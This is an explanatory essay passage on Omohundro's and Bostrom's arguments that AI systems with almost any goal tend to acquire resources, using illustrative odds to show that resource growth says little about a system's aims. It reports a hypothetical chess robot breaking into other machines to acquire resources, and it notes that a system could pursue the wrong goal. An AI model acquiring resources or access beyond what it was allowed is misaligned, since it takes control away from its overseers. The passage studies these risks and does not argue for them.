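Growth in an AI system's resources reveals little about its aims. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced systems with almost any goal would tend to acquire resources, because computing power, energy and materials are useful for almost anything. In his example, a chess-playing robot would try to break into other machines and acquire resources to help it win, unless its designers took special care to prevent this.

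The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He also argued that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so people can't infer from a system's intelligence that its goals are good.

Some illustrative probabilities show what an observer can learn. Suppose a capable system that pursues the intended goal has a 90% chance of acquiring many machines, and so does an equally capable one that pursues something else. Seeing a system acquire machines then multiplies the odds that it has the intended goal by

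0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1

and leaves them unchanged. If an incapable system has only a 5% chance, the same observation multiplies the odds that the system is capable by 0.9 ÷ 0.05 = 18.

The company could learn more by checking what the machines do. A system that acquires hardware for another purpose will eventually use it, while one scored on growth has no reason to use more than it needs to keep growing. But machines that are in heavy use could still be working toward the wrong goal.

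The tendency that Omohundro and Bostrom describe has exceptions. Acquiring more machines takes money and effort, and a system with a modest task may already have enough of them. Its designers may also have trained it not to acquire anything without permission. A very capable system that stayed on one computer because its owners had told it to would get a growth score of zero.
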